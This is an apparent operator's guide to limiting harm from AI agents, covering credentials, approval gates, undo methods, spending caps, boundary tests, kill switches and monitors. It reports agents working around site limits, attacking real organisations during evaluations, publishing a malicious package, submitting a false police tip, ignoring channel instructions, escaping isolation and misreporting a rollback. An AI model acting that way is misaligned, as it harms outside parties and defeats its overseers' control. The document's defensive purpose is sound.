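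A secret can spread once the model has received it. In Azure SRE Agent, conversation threads can include excerpts from tool results and remain until someone deletes them, and memory files persist across sessions.

A filter for secrets has to work between the tool and the model. It replaces each secret it finds in a tool's result with a label such as "password removed" before the harness adds the result to the conversation. Microsoft is piloting such a filter internally. In Claude Code and Cowork, tool calls already pass through proxies that can inspect results before the model receives them. Anthropic uses these proxies mainly to look for planted instructions, and notes that a small, fast model can do the inspection.

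Simple rules can recognise keys that have a fixed format, but a password made of ordinary words is much harder to spot. A model used as a filter will catch some that the rules miss, but it will also make mistakes. Neither company gives figures for missed secrets. The filter also adds delay and can hide information the agent needs. For example, an agent investigating a failed login might have to know whether two services hold the same password. Replacing identical secrets with the same label would preserve that information without revealing the password.

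The filter protects the model's context and whatever the agent saves from it, but not necessarily the sandbox, where code may receive the raw result before the filter runs. A better option, where possible, is to give the agent a tool that never returns the secret, such as one that reads a database's settings but leaves out the password. If a secret gets through, someone should replace it and delete the copies.

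### Whose identity the agent uses

The operator also has to decide whose identity the agent uses to sign in. The easiest choice is the user's, because this needs no new account and the user's existing permissions apply. On consumer websites it may be the only choice, since the site often can't distinguish an agent from a person and may have no way to register agents.

The drawback is that nobody can tell afterwards whether the person or the agent acted. Fisher and Galluzzo argue that this weakens accountability most where proof of who acted matters, as in payments and health records. The agent also gets access that the user meant to use selectively. Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026) argues that an agent lacks the user's discretion and will eventually misuse such access by accident. Auth0 has an interest in this argument because it sells a service that issues short-lived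 tokens to agents, but NIST reaches much the same conclusion.

Thakker reports a case from this year in which agents on one engineer's account spent roughly $500,000 on cloud infrastructure in about 36 hours. Separate accounts would have made it possible to set a spending limit for each agent and to shut one off without locking out the engineer.

When people with different permissions share an agent, giving it only its own identity brings back the confused deputy problem. Microsoft's caller groups address this within one product. Thakker's more general rule depends on whom the agent is working for.

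An agent that sorts support tickets does a job for the business, so it runs under its own identity, with permission to read the queue and change only labels and routing. An agent that changes infrastructure for an engineer also has its own identity, but each request carries the engineer's identity too. The agent can do only what both it and the engineer are permitted to do, and the logs record both identities. Thakker would also separate proposing a change from applying it, so that an agent's change goes through the same review as a person's.

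Azure SRE Agent can depart from this rule only when its own identity lacks permission for an operation. It can then ask the user for approval and act with the user's authority, keeping the user's token until the task ends. This is useful when an outage needs a fix that nobody anticipated. But the agent's own permissions then no longer limit what it can do, so a hurried approval could give it much more access than the operator planned.

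NIST's work on these questions is still at an early stage. In February, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) opened a project with the paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). The center asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last for only one task, whether to tie it to particular hardware or software, and how to issue, update and revoke the agent's keys. The paper drew more than 600 responses.

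Fisher and Galluzzo's August post argued that agents should have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. NIST followed it on 27 October with a post by Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the ten tenets as calling for minimal, temporary and revocable access, and for a record of actions that the agent can't alter. The tenets also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to attempt.

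NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. Biometric Update reports that NIST plans demonstrations and a practice guide with example designs. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, is still soliciting comments and treats the choice between a demonstration and other outputs as open. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.)

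Operators can stop sharing passwords with agents before the guide comes out. Fisher and Galluzzo point out that standards such as OAuth 2.0 already support short-lived tokens with narrow permissions that work only with a named service. Consumer websites and long chains of agents are harder to handle. For consumer websites, work on credentials that tie an agent to its user is at an early stage. In a long chain of agents, each service has to identify who made the original request and how much authority that person passed on.

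## Limiting harm from actions that are permitted but wrong

Suppose a customer tells the shop that a $40 mug arrived cracked and attaches a photo. The support agent mistakes a shadow for a crack and refunds the order. The refund is a mistake, but every limit described so far allows it, because the role includes refunds, the task concerns this order, the amount is within the refund limit, and the money goes back to the card that paid.

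A rule strict enough to block this refund would also block correct refunds that look like it. The operator can instead require someone to approve the action, make it reversible, or cap the combined total of such actions. Approval suits actions that are rare, serious and easy for the approver to judge, such as shutting down a production server. Reversal suits frequent changes to files and records that the operator controls, provided someone notices mistakes in time. Caps suit large numbers of small actions whose effects can be added up, such as refunds.

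### Why people approve almost everything

Anthropic found that Claude Code users accepted about 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026. Neither figure shows that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would also have accepted 97% of the prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless.

To test whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers do a coding task in a test environment, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

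The 13.6% figure probably understates the rate for a developer guarding a live database, since the testers had nothing of their own at risk. The decline over a session is more worrying, because it fits what Anthropic saw in real use, where people paid less attention as prompts accumulated. But testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start, which would explain part of the decline.

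Many users turn off permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people do read requests that are infrequent and describe something they care about. But Microsoft points out that once a user approves a plan, everything the agent does afterward runs unchecked.

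A sandbox also reduces the number of permission prompts, because commands that stay inside it don't need approval. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut these prompts by 84%. This figure measures interruptions, not harm. The safety benefit is indirect, because the remaining prompts are fewer and mostly concern leaving the sandbox, so they are more worth reading.

The shop could similarly let the agent issue refunds of up to $100 alone and have a person approve anything larger. The approver would then have time to look at the photo.

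### Automatic review

In Claude Code's auto mode, a language model reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without review. For most other actions, including shell commands, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. The agent's explanations therefore can't persuade the reviewer, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach the reviewer directly.

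A quick check flags anything doubtful, and the model then reasons more carefully about the flagged actions. The quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 6.6% of overeager actions (those beyond what the user had authorised). Adding the careful step cut blocked harmless calls to 0.4% but raised missed overeager actions to 17%. In a run of 200 harmless calls, needless blocks would fall from about 17 to fewer than one. After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way.

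| Figure | What Anthropic measured | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 93% of prompts accepted | Claude Code users' answers to permission prompts | How many accepted commands were harmful |
| 84% fewer prompts | Sandboxing in Anthropic's internal use | Whether less harm occurred |
| 0.4% of harmless calls blocked | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | The rate for other kinds of work |
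| 17% of overeager actions missed | 52 real actions from employees' sessions | The precise rate, since 52 cases are compatible with anything from about 9% to 30% |

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared version history.

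Vague requests are therefore the hard case. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 prompts that made the goal clear but not the target or the acceptable risk. Auto mode missed 81% of the resulting actions that exceeded the user's authority, partly because agents often got the same effect by editing project files, which auto mode doesn't review. Among the actions it did review, it missed 70.3% of those that exceeded the user's authority and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

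In the study with paid testers, by contrast, auto mode blocked 89% of the planted commands. The results differ so much because a planted, clearly dangerous command is easy to recognise, while an ambiguous request may not contain enough information to tell what the user wanted. Anthropic has also strengthened the reviewer since Ji and colleagues' test in April. Operators whose users write short, loose instructions should expect a miss rate well above 17%.

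Auto mode is still better than an inattentive person. It blocked 800 planted commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that it had allowed. Having both review every command would have raised the share caught from 89.0% with auto mode alone to 89.6%.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

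### Giving the approver better evidence

The text of a command often doesn't show what it will do. `make clean && make` normally deletes temporary build files and rebuilds a program, but the project's Makefile determines what gets deleted, and a badly written one could delete the source code.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs each command before deciding whether to keep its effects. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's container and runs the command there with the network off. It records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. A language model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

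One test used 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking project tool deletes or overwrites a file it shouldn't touch. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With Caper, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 35.3–94.1% for six existing systems. The report of effects accounted for most of the difference. The same reviewing model blocked 61.8% of the safe versions without the report and 1.0% with it.

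On a broader benchmark of 682 tasks, harm fell from 19.7% without any approval to 6.7% with Caper, while the six other systems ranged from 14.8% to 21.2%. One of the six was auto mode, but Wu and colleagues ran it with an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so its result doesn't measure the product people use. The reviewing model took a median of 3.2 seconds per decision, and the sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command. None of the tests included an attacker who knew about Caper and wrote code that would behave well during the trial run.

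A trial run is impossible for actions that affect something outside the container, such as making a payment or changing a live server. For these, Microsoft proposes that a guard outside the agent's reasoning assess the operation, the target and the evidence together.

| | Supports going ahead | Supports asking a person |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Restart a machine | Shut it down |
| Target | A disposable test machine | A machine that production depends on |
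| Evidence | Proof that the machine is unresponsive | A missing or invented check |

A guard that required current evidence would have stopped Azure SRE Agent from mistakenly shutting down a virtual machine. A fixed rule requiring all five safety checks would also have prevented the shutdown, so the guard would be more useful for actions that no rule covers.

The guard would have to collect at least some of the evidence itself, because if it accepted the agent's summary, a false memory would count as evidence. It would also have to cover every route to the action. In August 2026 Microsoft was still building the guard and called it the least settled part of the design. A person still had to approve every change, and deletions were blocked. Microsoft hasn't published any results for the guard.

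### Four ways to reverse an action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. A full record of that state has to exist, the person or program responsible has to be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and nobody outside can have seen or acted on the change. PocketOS had surviving backups but couldn't restore them itself, so it spent two days without its data.

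| Method | How it works | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Software saves the whole state before a run or a risky step and can put it back | Code, documents, test databases | Restoring it can erase other people's later work |
| Delayed deletion | The system hides a deleted item and keeps it for a set period | Files, storage volumes, accounts | Someone has to notice within that period |
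| Separate backup | A copy sits where the agent's credentials don't work | Data the operator can't afford to lose | Changes since the last copy are lost |
| Compensating action | A new action offsets the earlier one | Bookings, payments, permissions | It may cost money, fail or leave traces |

Waghmare and Sufi tested snapshots on a text file that a colleague had edited after the agent. Restoring the snapshot erased the colleague's work in all eight tests. A merge that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit in the four tests where the two edits were in separate paragraphs. In the other four, where both edits changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. Restoring a snapshot is therefore safest when the agent works on its own copy or nobody else has changed anything since the snapshot was taken.

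Delayed deletion, which Railway extended to its API after the PocketOS incident, only works if the agent can't skip the delay. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes how Google's Antigravity agent, while clearing one project's cache, ran a command that deleted the user's entire drive partition. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. The storage system therefore has to impose the delay on every deletion, whichever command the agent uses.

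Compensating actions come from database design, where the Saga pattern pairs each step of a long job with one that offsets it. If the job fails partway, software runs the offsetting steps in reverse order. For example, an agent that has booked a flight and a hotel but can't get a car would cancel the hotel and then the flight. *POLAR* (2026) describes two agent systems built this way. SagaLLM has a language model write the offsetting actions while it plans the job. STRATUS keeps a list of the actions taken, and a separate undo agent reverses them if they made the system worse.

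Offsetting an action may not restore the earlier state. An airline may charge a fee to cancel a booking. To reverse a mistaken refund, a shop would have to charge the customer again, and the customer might refuse or have closed the card.

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 MCP servers by how well someone could undo their effects. Of the 203 tools that change something, they labelled 31 as restorable, 18 as possible to offset, 39 as hard to recover from and 115 as irreversible. These labels are drafts and, if anything, may overstate how much is reversible. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI help, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, 67 were more pessimistic and 6 were less pessimistic.

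In a replay of 1,209 recorded runs without attacks, requiring human approval only for actions labelled hard to undo would not have reduced the number of requests. A gate based on these labels would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that separated reading from writing. Asking only about high-severity actions would have cut this to 1,087 requests, but it would have asked about only 9 of 29 harmful actions from runs where an attack had succeeded, compared with 18 for the simple rule.

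Few agent systems can undo their actions. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and rollback was rarest for effects outside the agent's own system.

### How well agents recover from mistakes

Restoring a saved state works well for files. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) saved the project files and the agent's conversation before each model decision. A stuck agent could pick an earlier point, and software then restored both and added a note about what had gone wrong. On 82 long engineering tasks with GPT-5.4, this raised the success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%.

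The conversation and the files had to be rewound together. When only the conversation was rewound, success fell to 43.9%, which is worse than not rewinding at all. The agent was presumably working from a history that no longer matched its files.

In one task, an agent had to catalogue image files, including six that were deliberately malformed, and overwrote those six by running the catalogue program with a wrong setting. An agent that carried on after the mistake made new malformed files that didn't match the originals. Restarting from scratch brought the originals back but discarded the agent's earlier repairs. Rewinding to just before the faulty command restored the originals and kept the repairs.

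These results depend on the agent receiving a signal that something is wrong. The benchmark reported the first unmet requirement after each attempt, but such feedback is rare in real work. AgentRewind is also limited to restoring workspace files.

Agents do much worse when they have to find and repair a mistake with their ordinary tools. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested 12 models by having them continue from 129 saved situations, each just after a real agent mistake, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line. To recover fully, an agent had to fix the error without damaging anything else and finish the task. In tasks with a customer, it also had to tell the customer about the mistake.

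| Help given to the agent | Full recoveries, best model | Full recoveries, all models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 2% |
| A notice that an earlier action was wrong | 15% | 2% |
| The location of the error | 16% | 2% |
| A repair plan | 27% | 5% |

GPT-6.1-sol did best. Most of the other models were small or older, and newer ones may do better. Some of the errors were also impossible to fix. Of the errors in GPT-6.1-sol's tests that Dokme and colleagues had shown to be fixable, it fully recovered from 54% when given a plan.

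Agents often don't report their own mistakes. In telecom and banking tasks, GPT-6.1-sol told the customer about the error in 74% of runs without a plan, but no other model did so in more than 6%. A completed task is also weak evidence that the error was fixed. In a set of personal-app tasks, 40 of the 84 successful runs left the original error in place, including some that left a duplicate payment. It is safer for ordinary software or a person to reverse the error, with the agent at most suggesting the reversal.

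Retrying can make things worse when the agent doesn't know whether an action worked. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this by letting an action succeed and then dropping the confirmation. Two small Llama models handled 12 business workflows, such as subscription renewals and wire transfers. Simple retrying duplicated an effect in 53% of trials.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when the agent repeats a request, so that the server can recognise and ignore the repeat. Keys eliminated duplicates in the three workflows whose servers checked them, but most servers didn't, so duplicates across all 12 workflows fell only to 45%. The shop should therefore confirm that its payment company checks these keys, and build each key from the order and the refund request so that a retry uses the same key.

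### What nobody can undo

Deleting a message doesn't help once an outsider has read it, and the same is true of disclosed customer data and leaked passwords. In Wu and colleagues' larger benchmark, a system that let agents act and then review their own file changes ended with slightly more harm than one with no approval at all (21.2% against 19.7%). They explain that an agent can't recall a credential after sending it.

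Other effects are permanent because they change someone else's position. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes an agent that removed another member from a waitlist while exploring a booking system. The agent then reported that it couldn't restore the member's place.

An agent's error often becomes impossible to repair as soon as it is made. Dokme and colleagues went through 30 recorded runs step by step and found nine errors for which they could determine exactly when repair became impossible. In all nine, this happened at the faulty action itself. Another 14 errors were still fixable at the end of the run.

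When an agent causes harm that can't be undone, people can only limit the consequences, for instance by replacing a leaked password and warning those affected. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats this as a choice between imperfect options, such as restoring a computer, scanning it for malware or disconnecting it from the network.

Human approval is therefore most useful for irreversible actions. Where there are too many to approve, a delay can help. The shop could hold each of the agent's emails for ten minutes so that a person or another program can cancel it. The delay doesn't help if neither checks the queue, and it works poorly for live chat.

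### Calculating the blast radius

Approval and reversal both depend on someone recognising a mistake, but a cap on totals stops the agent after a fixed amount whether or not anyone does.

Take an invented refund agent that handles 2,000 cases a day, each in its own run. One run in 1,000 is faulty, so about two go wrong each day. If every run can reach all of the shop's 40,000 refundable orders, and these average $80, one faulty run could pay out:

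40,000 × $80 = $3.2 million

Now suppose that software outside the model limits each run to one refund under $500. A faulty run then loses less than $500. With *n* runs a day, a chance *p* that a run is faulty and a limit *L* per run:

expected daily loss < *n* × *p* × *L* = 2,000 × 0.001 × $500 = $1,000

This is an upper bound. If the mistaken refunds were of average size, two a day would cost about $160.

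The calculation assumes that a run can't start other runs or use their limits, and that a refund counts toward the limit as soon as the agent sends the request. If the refund counted only after confirmation, a lost reply would let the agent pay twice, as in the tests by Sah and colleagues. The calculation counts only refunded money as a loss, so it leaves out harms such as an angry customer or a leaked address. The one-in-1,000 rate is invented too, and a real operator wouldn't know it precisely, but the $500 limit on one run holds whatever the rate is.

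### Faults that all runs share

If faults occur independently across runs, days with many faulty runs are rare. With an average of two faulty runs a day, more than ten would occur on about one day in 120,000.

But runs of the same agent share a model, a prompt, tools and data, so a bad update could make all 2,000 runs faulty on the same day. If every run refunded almost its full $500 limit, the total loss would approach 2,000 × $500 = $1 million. If each run could refund only its own order, and no more than the order's price, the loss would be nearer to 2,000 × $80 = $160,000.

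The average loss does not show this risk. Suppose an update makes every run faulty once in 1,000 days, and no run is faulty otherwise. Each run still has a one-in-1,000 chance of being faulty, so the expected loss is under $1,000 a day. But the shop would lose nothing for years and then up to $1 million in one day.

A daily cap *C* on refunds from all runs together limits that day:

greatest daily loss ≤ the smaller of *n* × *L* and *C*

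With a $20,000 cap, the results are:

| Limits | Most one faulty run can lose | Most the shop can lose if every run is faulty that day |
|---|---|---|
| Access to all orders | $3.2 million | $3.2 million |
| One refund under $500 per run | Under $500 | Under $1 million |
| One refund under $500 per run, and $20,000 a day in total | Under $500 | $20,000 |

The cap has to leave room for normal business. At $80 each, $20,000 covers 250 refunds, or one in eight cases. If the shop usually refunds one case in ten, it pays out about $16,000 a day and rarely reaches the cap. After a recall or a bad shipment, the cap would stop legitimate refunds by mid-morning. An attacker could also use up the cap to block everyone else's refunds. Once it reaches the cap, the agent could queue further refunds for a person to review, but a person facing hundreds of them may start approving without looking.

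The counter has to be outside the individual runs and cover every agent and tool that can issue refunds. As with the refund rule, it has to record each amount before the payment goes out.

A $20,000 refund cap that resets at midnight limits only each day's loss. If nobody investigates, a fault that reaches the cap every day costs $600,000 in 30 days, so someone should have to find the cause before refunds resume. A smaller fault might never reach the cap. If normal refunds total $16,000 a day, up to $4,000 a day in mistaken ones would stay within it, or $120,000 a month. Only checking a sample of refunds would reveal them.

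Caps also do little against a single catastrophic action. PocketOS lost its database in one deletion, which even a limit of one deletion a day would have allowed. Caps work better against repeated actions, as in the case of the agents that spent about $500,000 on cloud infrastructure in 36 hours.

The operator can limit the harm from shared faults by changing only some runs at a time. The shop could give a new version of the agent 100 of the 2,000 daily cases and its own cap of $1,000. A bad update would then cost at most $1,000 on its first day. A wrong price in the order database would still affect both versions, so the shop still needs the overall cap.

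## Testing the limits and watching them in operation

The shop's $20,000 refund cap could look correct in the settings and still fail, for example because one route to the payment system skips the counter. An operator can check this by trying to exceed the cap in a test copy of the system. They could lower it to $10, attempt two $6 refunds by different routes, and confirm that the second is refused.

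### Six boundary tests

The other limits need the same kind of test. Each test in the table is an attempt at something the agent should be unable to do, on a target where success would cause no harm.

| Test | Harmless target | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Contact a forbidden address | A web server the operator owns, left off the approved list | The connection fails, and the server's log shows no request |
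| Read a file outside the workspace | A file with a made-up phrase in it | An error from the shell, from each file tool and through a link inside the workspace |
| Call a tool the role lacks | A dummy tool that only writes a log entry | A refusal, and no log entry |
| Seek the same effect through another permitted tool | A test order in a copy of the payment system | No refund appears by any route |
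| Reuse an expired credential | A login for an empty test account | The service rejects it |
| Make the policy gate unavailable | A test copy of the gate, switched off | Every call that needs the gate stops |

The operator should confirm each result at the target, because an agent's account can be wrong, as when the Replit agent was wrong about the rollback. Each test also needs a permitted version that succeeds. If the runtime can't open an approved site either, the network may be down.

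An ordinary script should test the limits. If a tester instead asks the agent to open a forbidden site and the model declines, the test doesn't show whether the limit would have blocked the request. Ajar submits its calls directly to the gate for the same reason.

Looking for other routes around a limit is the hardest test to finish, because nobody can list every route in advance. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that several Claude models used link-shortening services to get around a length limit on some of Anthropic's web tools, which was meant to block unwanted actions such as injection attacks.

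A capable model can help find such routes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to have the model inspect the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape. The test should run without internet access, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, and the testers should tell the model to stop and report if it succeeds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes similar continual tests, in which teams of the company's strongest models try to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from.

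Failed escape attempts suggest that the limits hold but don't prove that escape is impossible. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, which is 1% after 300 attempts. A scripted test of a fixed rule doesn't need this repetition, because the same call under the same settings should produce the same result.

The test with the gate switched off matters because some products keep running when a limit is missing, as Claude Code does by default when its sandbox can't start. Stopping every call also has a drawback, because the shop would need staff who can issue refunds by hand during an outage.

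The operator should repeat all six tests after any change to the model, tools or configuration. A new model can find gaps that earlier models never tried. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model after it showed failures that existing tests had missed. In a passage quoted in NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*, OpenAI explained that earlier models stopped when they hit a limit, but this one often kept trying. It once posted to public GitHub repositories after being told to work only through Slack. Tools also change without notice. Microsoft found that an MCP server could expand what it offered after approval, and that the protocol could not detect this.

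### An open connection that nobody checked

Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations show what can happen when a team relies on a limit without testing it. In these exercises, a model tries to break into a practice network and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. Some models broke into the systems of real organisations while looking for the text.

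Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports three incidents across six of 141,006 runs. In the most serious, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran in the hour or so before the registry removed it. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

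Anthropic and Irregular both wrongly believed that the environment was sealed, and the prompt stated this as fact. A request to a forbidden address before each run would have exposed the mistake. The request has to come from every machine the model can control during the exercise, because a sealed starting machine may connect to one that isn't sealed. If the check took one second per run, it would have added about 39 hours of machine time across all 141,006 runs, while a single run in the incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

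An alert on outside traffic would have caught the problem later, but still during the runs. Anthropic had neither safeguard, and acknowledged in August that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration itself. It now tells its partners to verify isolation before every evaluation.

Anthropic also changed its advice on prompts, and now recommends "You should not access the internet" over "You do not have internet access". If the network is open by mistake, the first wording still applies, but the second is false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as fake.

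In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, after a closer study, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model had stopped on its own after identifying its target as real, but when researchers re-ran it from points in the same record, it usually continued.

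In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. All these models had instructions to attack something, and the models in the real incidents ran without the safeguards of the released products, so these rates are a poor guide to how a support agent would behave. They do show why operators can't rely on the model to detect a missing network boundary. Anthropic believes isolation would have prevented every incident if it had worked as intended.

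Finding the incidents afterwards was much harder than checking a connection. The July search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. An operator who keeps a complete list of runs, with the network access each one had, would know which transcripts to search.

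### Agents that need the live internet

A connection check can't help when the agent is supposed to have internet access, so the operator has to limit which sites the agent may use and what it may do there. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the testers had deliberately connected it.

Anthropic's report of 9 October covers less serious actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Others look like ordinary mistakes. Search Engine Journal describes a run in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form but submitted it several times, apparently expecting another confirmation page.

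In another run, the same model was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days later.

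A gate that let the agent read pages but blocked it from submitting forms would probably have stopped both submissions. The operator can test the gate by having the agent submit a form on a dummy site and checking that nothing arrives. Some sites accept changes through ordinary page requests, so the gate also needs testing on the kinds of site the agent will use.

Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. It also dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline. In Anthropic's tests, its new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases. Stopping known cases is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't show how many new ones the tools would catch.

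### Code that runs before the limits start

A limit can work correctly but take effect too late. When a developer opens a project in Claude Code, a prompt lets them choose whether to trust the folder. Early versions read the project's settings before showing this prompt, and those settings could include commands to run automatically. A developer who downloaded a stranger's project to review it could therefore run the stranger's code without having agreed to trust the folder.

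Anthropic received three reports of similar flaws between mid-2025 and January 2026. Each fix delayed reading the project's settings until the user had accepted the trust prompt. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its settings as cautiously as a request from the internet.

To test for this, an operator can set up a project whose settings create an empty marker file at start-up, then open the project and decline to trust it. If the marker file then exists, the program has the flaw. A program with this flaw could still pass all six boundary tests, because they start after the program has loaded.

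### How much an agent can do before it stops

In September, an OpenAI model in training reached the live internet through a network misconfiguration. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run didn't stop automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether it should stop. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

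*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, which OpenAI introduced in November and which can halt a research job. Each job gets an ID, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the ID still has permission before producing output. After a stop order, the software stops producing output for that job, but this can take up to 35 seconds because the system temporarily stores permissions to cope with the volume of requests. If Control Room fails, every job loses access to the model. The halt doesn't rely on the job's own code, which researchers change often.

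The number of calls an agent can make in that time is:

calls = number of agents × calls per second per agent × seconds

The table compares 35 seconds with the two and a half hours in September. The rates are illustrative except in the last row, which uses the call rate of the runaway agent in Cyera's records. That agent made 2.3 million calls over a weekend, taken here as 48 hours.

| Agents and rate | Calls in 35 seconds | Calls in 2.5 hours |
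|---|---|---|
| One agent, one call every 3 seconds | About 12 | 3,000 |
| 100 agents at the same rate | About 1,170 | 300,000 |
| One runaway agent, about 13 calls a second | About 470 | About 120,000 |

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when the stop order arrives. Under the August rules described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaced. Staff then had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, or else pause the activity. A run making one call every three seconds could make about 1,200 calls if the alert, the review and the shutdown each took the full time allowed. Nearly all of that delay comes from noticing the problem and deciding what to do. The monitoring adds an estimated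 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

Anthropic's new monitor for evaluations avoids most of the delay. When it detects an attempt to escape or unexpected internet access, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This works only for actions the monitor recognises. Some of Anthropic's other monitors, which review transcripts afterwards, would have missed the malicious package because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A simple rule that raises an alarm on any outside connection from a sealed runtime avoids this error because it doesn't take the model's reasoning into account.

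An operator can test a monitor by replaying an old incident. OpenAI did this with its July incident, in which models escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In the replay, the new monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. The designers of the monitoring already knew about this incident, so a new one might take longer to detect.

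Even an instant halt can't undo a call that has already gone through, but limits on amounts still apply during any delay before a run stops. For example, a support run limited to one refund can't issue twelve during a 35-second delay.

### Revoking access

Halting the model doesn't end everything it started. CIOL notes that the underlying process may keep running after Control Room cuts off the model, so a script could continue to send requests. To stop a run completely, someone needs to:

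1. Block further model output for the run and all its sub-agents.
2. Cut the runtime's network connection and end its processes.
3. Revoke the run's credentials at the services that accept them, then try one to confirm that it fails.
4. Cancel queued emails, pending payments and scheduled restarts.
5. Save the logs and a copy of the disk before discarding the runtime.

Some services keep accepting a revoked token until it expires, so the operator should find out which ones do before an emergency. Revoking access is easier when each run has its own credentials, like Claude Cowork's session tokens. A timed rehearsal with a harmless agent would show whether the staff on duty know which run to stop and have permission to stop it.

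### The log an investigator needs

Microsoft asks whether its platform can trace every consequential action to the person who asked for it, the authority behind it and the evidence that supported it. For the $40 refund on order 5512, a useful entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Caller | The customer who placed order 5512, signed in |
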